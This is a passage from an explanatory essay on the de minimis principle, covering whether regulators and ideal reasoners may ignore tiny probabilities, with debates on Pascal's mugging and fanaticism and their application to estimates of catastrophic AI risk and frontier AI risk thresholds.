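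The local half of this dilemma shows a defect in cutoffs that expected values do not share. Suppose that a precaution costs each town $10,000 and removes the risk. At $6 million a death, it prevents an expected loss of $60,000 per town, so a town that compares costs and benefits will buy it. If all the towns do, they spend $10 million to prevent an expected loss of $60 million, which is what a national regulator would also recommend. But if each official rounds her town's share of the risk down to zero, no town buys the precaution, and the $60 million expected loss remains.

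The global half is a less persuasive objection to Adler. A national regulator can take a few seconds to multiply the individual risk by the number of people exposed, without predicting every future chemical. The result would be incomplete, but so is every usable method, and the decision-cost defence requires only that the time and effort saved outweigh the mistakes. A cutoff based on one chemical's expected deaths nationwide might meet that test, though it would miss the combined effect of many chemicals that each fell just below it.

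Aven and Seif (2022) defended the principle in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*. They observed that most of the debate had relied on probabilities, and they brought in views on which risk also involves uncertainty. They called the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective" for handling risk in practice. One estimate of one in a million may come from decades of data and another from a guess, so it would make sense to ignore a risk with a low estimate only when the evidence for that estimate is strong.

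Lundgren and Stefánsson had partly anticipated this. They compared a coin known to be fair with a coin known to have either two heads or two tails. Someone should give each a probability of one half of landing heads, although she is much surer of the estimate for the fair coin. They accepted that a threshold might vary with the quality of the evidence, but argued that the same problems would arise at every level of uncertainty that had a threshold. Stefánsson and Lundgren answered the defence in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). They said that it had shown where their argument needed clarification, and they set out to provide it. Better evidence does not help in the example of the towns, because the expected number of deaths is still ten even if everyone is certain that the risk is exactly one in a million.

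### Ignoring a risk that costs nothing to avoid

Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to rules that delete small risks completely. In their example, two options lead to the following results in three possible states of the world. The numbers only rank the results, and higher is better.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Option A is at least as good as B in every state and better in the third, so one should prefer A under the principle of statewise dominance. But if the third state is improbable enough for the rule to delete it, the two options look equally good.

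This could easily happen in practice. Suppose a risk analyst must rank paints for a playground only by their effects on health. One paint contains a chemical that causes cancer in children with a very rare condition, and another is harmless but otherwise identical. The third state is the one in which a child with the condition comes to the playground. An analyst who deletes this state will rank the paints equally, although choosing the harmless one has no downside. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this is enough to reject any rule that ignores small risks completely.

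Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, offers two replies. His theory uses normic risk instead of probability to decide what people may ignore, but the objection and the replies apply to both kinds of threshold. The first reply is to accept the result, since anyone who may legitimately ignore the third state may also treat A and B as equivalent. The second is to break ties with ordinary expected utility, in which case the analyst would choose the harmless paint. She would have to reconsider the outcomes she had deleted, but only when two options were otherwise equal, which Smith thinks is unusual.

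The tie-breaker restores statewise dominance, but a slight change to the example brings back much of the problem. Suppose the harmful paint is a dollar cheaper and carries a 5 in 10 million chance of causing one fatal cancer. At $6 million a death, the expected loss is $3. An analyst with a one-in-a-million cutoff ignores that risk, so the options are no longer tied and she buys the harmful paint to save a dollar. For an ideal reasoner, this is a mistake. A regulator with limited time might accept a few such mistakes from a rule that saved her a great deal of work, but here the rule only saves her from multiplying two numbers.

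## Whether even an ideal reasoner may ignore tiny probabilities

Adler's ideal regulator doesn't need a cutoff because she maximizes expected value. Some philosophers deny that a perfectly rational person has to do this. They argue that if she maximizes expected value, a very unlikely disaster can determine her decisions, provided it is bad enough.

The philosopher Martin Smith, who proposed the normic threshold for rights, imagines a stranger who demands his wallet. When Smith refuses, the stranger says he has the authority to order a nuclear strike and will do so unless Smith hands it over. Smith doesn't believe him but can't completely rule it out. If the probability is one in a billion and the war would kill 5 billion people, the expected loss from keeping the wallet is five lives, so anyone who maximizes expected utility must give it up. A lower probability may not change this conclusion.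 At one in 100 billion, the expected loss is 0.05 deaths, or $300,000 at $6 million a death, which is still more than most wallets contain. The loss is also greater if Smith counts the people who would never be born.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced and named the problem in a 2007 blog post, "Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities". In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), the mugger promises a fantastic reward instead of making a threat. Bradley Monton used the problem to argue against expected utility theory in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019).

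### A cutoff as a standard of rationality

Smith concludes that ignoring a small risk can be right even when it saves no effort. In a note, he cites Adler for the opposite view, that ignoring such risks is "something that an ideal reasoner should dispense with", and replies that "this is not the right picture".

The first rule Smith considers is to delete every outcome with a probability below some threshold, rescale the remaining probabilities, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Adler offered the same calculation only as a shortcut, which can lead a planner to the wrong choice. Under the new proposal, known as probability discounting, that choice is not a mistake, even if the full calculation would have taken her no time or effort.

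Nobody has derived the right threshold from first principles. In Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck explains how Monton sets his by working backward from a coin game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Monton would pay only $50 to play, as if games of more than 50 flips could not happen, which puts his threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion. That is far below any agency's cutoff, and too low to let him ignore Smith's stranger at one in a billion.

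Smith finds two problems with the rule. Suppose someone wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting, and he ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 15,000. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If he lists the two kinds as separate outcomes, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he ignores both and drills. If he lists them as one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10,000 and he has to consider it. With ordinary expected utility, he would get the same answer either way. He can't solve this by describing outcomes as finely as possible, because drilling could release millions of slightly different mixtures of plaster, wood and concrete dust, each less likely than the threshold. If he ignores them all, he has nothing left to calculate with.

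The other problem is a death lottery, similar to Smith's Russian roulette for toast. He would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, but he would not get them by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one ticket means death, however many blank tickets there were. Yet with enough blank tickets, a death in the lottery is less likely than a fatal accident on the drive, and its probability falls below any threshold. If both probabilities are below the threshold and the painkillers are slightly cheaper through the lottery, the rule favours the lottery. Ordinary expected utility does too, so the case also counts against Adler's formula.

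### Normic risk and its critics

Smith's proposed fix uses two measures of risk. Normic risk, which depends on how much special explanation an outcome would need, determines which outcomes a person may ignore. The remaining outcomes are then weighted by their probability.

Smith gives each outcome a whole number for its abnormality, with 0 for the most normal. The outcome "A or B" gets the lower of the numbers for A and B. If asbestos of either kind is normal enough to matter, then at least one of the two kinds is too, so nobody can justify ignoring the whole risk by splitting it. In the lottery, some ticket has to win, and no ticket's win would need more explanation than another's, so every ticket gets 0 and nobody may ignore the marked one. The stranger's threat would need a lot of explanation if it were true, so it gets a high number and Smith may ignore it.

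He may also hand it over, because Smith allows people to choose either by this rule or by ordinary expected utility. Adler's ideal regulator is therefore still rational on Smith's theory, though she isn't required to reason as she does.

Smith himself points out a problem with the theory. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 18 percent. But the collapse needs no more explanation than the failure of a single support, so if that failure is abnormal enough to ignore, the collapse is too. Smith leaves the problem open, and it is serious for engineers, whose structures can often fail in many ways.

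In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), Lundgren and Stefánsson repeated their objection about statewise dominance and added two others. The first is that some diseases, such as hypothyroidism, are abnormal but cheap to treat, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. The second is that the worst hazards are sometimes the most abnormal, so the theory would let people ignore the cases that matter most. For example, extreme levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials give off, are both more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels.

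Smith replied that abnormality depends on the evidence. Symptoms need explaining, so a doctor who sees them must not ignore the possibility of disease. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the chance of Lyme disease when he books a trip. A high radon level would need special explanation if careful tests had already found the materials safe, but not if the only evidence was that levels are low on average.

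Smith accepts that his theory can still permit people to ignore extremely severe outcomes, and he thinks it should. Suppose the route to one grocery shop passes diplomatic buildings. A driver who takes it is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, which might keep the envoy from urgent negotiations and so lead to nuclear war. If shoppers took this risk into account, it could outweigh distance and prices. Ignoring it seems right when choosing a grocery shop, but the example doesn't help an official responsible for millions of people decide when a disaster is abnormal enough to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson similarly complain that the theory gives decision-makers too little guidance on which outcomes they may ignore.

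### What it costs to ignore nothing

Those who reject every cutoff face the problem of fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a good outcome can outweigh a sure modest good if the outcome is good enough. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen retells a story about a woman with one year to live. The devil offers her ten years instead, with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each offer seems better than the last, but after 50,000 of them her chance of surviving is less than one in 10²¹. If she had stopped at ten billion years, it would have been over 99 percent. Adler's formula leads to fanaticism only if there is no limit to how valuable a world can be. A limit would prevent fanaticism without a cutoff, although a very high limit could still lead to choices that look fanatical.

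*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. At some point in a series like the devil's, someone who rejects it must either refuse to give up a tiny amount of probability, however much the prize increases, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. Her choices can also depend on irrelevant history. Suppose she does not think a long shot is better than a safe option, but is unsure how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which she cannot affect. If she is uncertain enough in the right way, adding that unknown amount to both options gives the long shot at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some. She must then prefer the long shot. Yet she knows that if she learned the true amount, she would stop preferring it, whatever the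 amount was.

Kosonen considers the debate unsettled, partly because fanatics also face problems. In some games with infinite expected value, they will pay to keep a prospect they could have kept for free. Even if an ideal reasoner could ignore odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, as in Wilkinson's main example, it would not follow that she could ignore odds of one in a million.

### Probabilities that the evidence cannot support

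Clatterbuck defends ignoring some tiny probabilities on different grounds. Evidence about far-fetched events is often too coarse to distinguish one tiny probability from another, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres is too coarse to distinguish a board 10.4 centimetres wide from one of 10.6. Nobody can tell, for example, whether the mugger's chance of being honest is one in a billion or one in 2 billion. The difference could matter, because someone who keeps her wallet might meet a second mugger who offers twice as much. Clatterbuck argues that when a person's evidence is too coarse for such comparisons, that person may treat the probabilities as zero.

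This challenges Adler's description of the ideal regulator, who assigns a definite probability to every outcome. Even a perfect reasoner cannot derive a definite probability from evidence that does not support one.

But the argument does not justify a fixed cutoff. Clatterbuck discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people can each fire a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If they all fire, they have about a 63 percent chance of success, but if each ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody fires. The chances are known in this case, so coarse evidence cannot justify ignoring them. Even if they were uncertain, Clatterbuck would favour firing, because a wasted missile is a much smaller loss than a missed chance to save the world. She finds it more reasonable to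 ignore tiny probabilities when there are many of them and they favour different actions.

### Catastrophic risk from AI

Arguments about AI catastrophe raise the same issues, although the philosophers who cite Adler's paper do so when discussing probability cutoffs, not AI. His distinction between simple and incremental probability is especially useful for these arguments because one can be high while the other is tiny.

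The probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster is nicknamed p(doom). In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support such figures, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise notes that there is no standard method for calculating them. But a cutoff of one in a million would matter only if the 10 percent estimate were at least 100,000 times too high.

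Someone who maximizes expected welfare might act on a risk of even one in a million. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can give up consumption to remove a risk of extinction that never exceeds that level. She would still give up a substantial share, particularly if she discounts the future only slightly and AI brings fast growth.

The programmer Bram Cohen, in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, compares warnings about AI to the mugger's pitch. He argues that if people gave in to such pitches, con artists would end up with nearly all the world's resources, so the right response is to ask for evidence. He is criticizing the claim that AI will inevitably cause Armageddon. It is reasonable to ask for evidence of that claim, but someone who calls a disaster inevitable is not relying on a tiny probability.

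A high p(doom) does not fully answer the comparison. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines a stranger who says that God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to hell, and who offers to prevent it in return for someone's wallet. The probability of hell is 50 percent, but the chance that handing over the wallet makes a difference is tiny. People who work on AI safety therefore need to show that they have a reasonable chance of averting a catastrophe. Thornley thinks they do, since the outcome is still open and almost anyone is a few steps removed from the people who will shape it.

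Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10 percent and that a research grant would lower it by one in a billion. The simple probability, 10 percent, is far above any agency's cutoff, while the incremental probability, one in a billion, is far below it. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the grant saves eight lives in expectation. At $6 million a life, that is worth $48 million, so under Adler's formula the grant is worth making if it costs less than that. If a government could cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, the incremental probability would be 5 percent, and the comparison with a mugging would not arise.

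If the funder uses a cutoff, she has the same problem as the man with asbestos in his wall, because her decision depends on how she describes the possibilities. If she lists only extinction and survival, both are likely, so she deletes neither and the grant keeps its full value. If she separately lists the case in which humanity survives only because of the grant, she deletes that case because its probability is one in a billion, and the grant then has no value.

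In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) prefers the first description, because people should care about how well things turn out, not the difference they make. It follows that ignoring small probabilities does not prevent fanaticism about extinction. Bostrom estimated that a future civilization could support 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Tarsney constructs a rule that ignores small differences in probability instead, but following it makes people's preferences circular. They would accept a long series of trades, each offering a nearly certain small gain for a tiny added risk of disaster, and end up with a certain loss. He suggests that rationality may require neither fanaticism nor its opposite.

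*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* defends work on small risks by pointing to ones that people already take seriously. Pilots train for jet engine failure, which happens about once in 400,000 flight hours. Astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the planet, though the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. These examples also count against regulators' one-in-a-million cutoffs, but they leave open whether a probability as small as 10⁻⁶⁰ may be ignored.

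However, engineers have records of engine failures, while nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes. Clatterbuck warns that donors may count the small chance that a project prevents a catastrophe and forget the small chance that it hastens one. If the first chance is 3 in a billion and the second is 2 in a billion, the project lowers the overall risk. If the figures are reversed, the project raises it. The evidence may be too coarse to tell which is true, and that uncertainty is a better reason to hesitate over the grant than the smallness of the probability.

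A numerical limit on AI risk determines which risks a company may accept, not which it may ignore. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, observed that international bodies had not yet agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate. Under the kind of limit described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a company whose estimated risk is above the limit must add safety measures and assess the risk again. Suppose the limit on the chance of human extinction were 1 in 10,000 and a company's system carried a risk of 1 in 20,000. That is still 400,000 expected deaths, so the company would have good reason to halve the risk if it could do so cheaply.

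Some industries use two risk thresholds. A risk above the higher one is unacceptable, and companies must make a risk between the two as low as is reasonably practicable. Adler's broad definition of a de minimis test could cover both thresholds if they were low enough, but a company may stop looking for ways to reduce a risk only when the risk is below the lower one.
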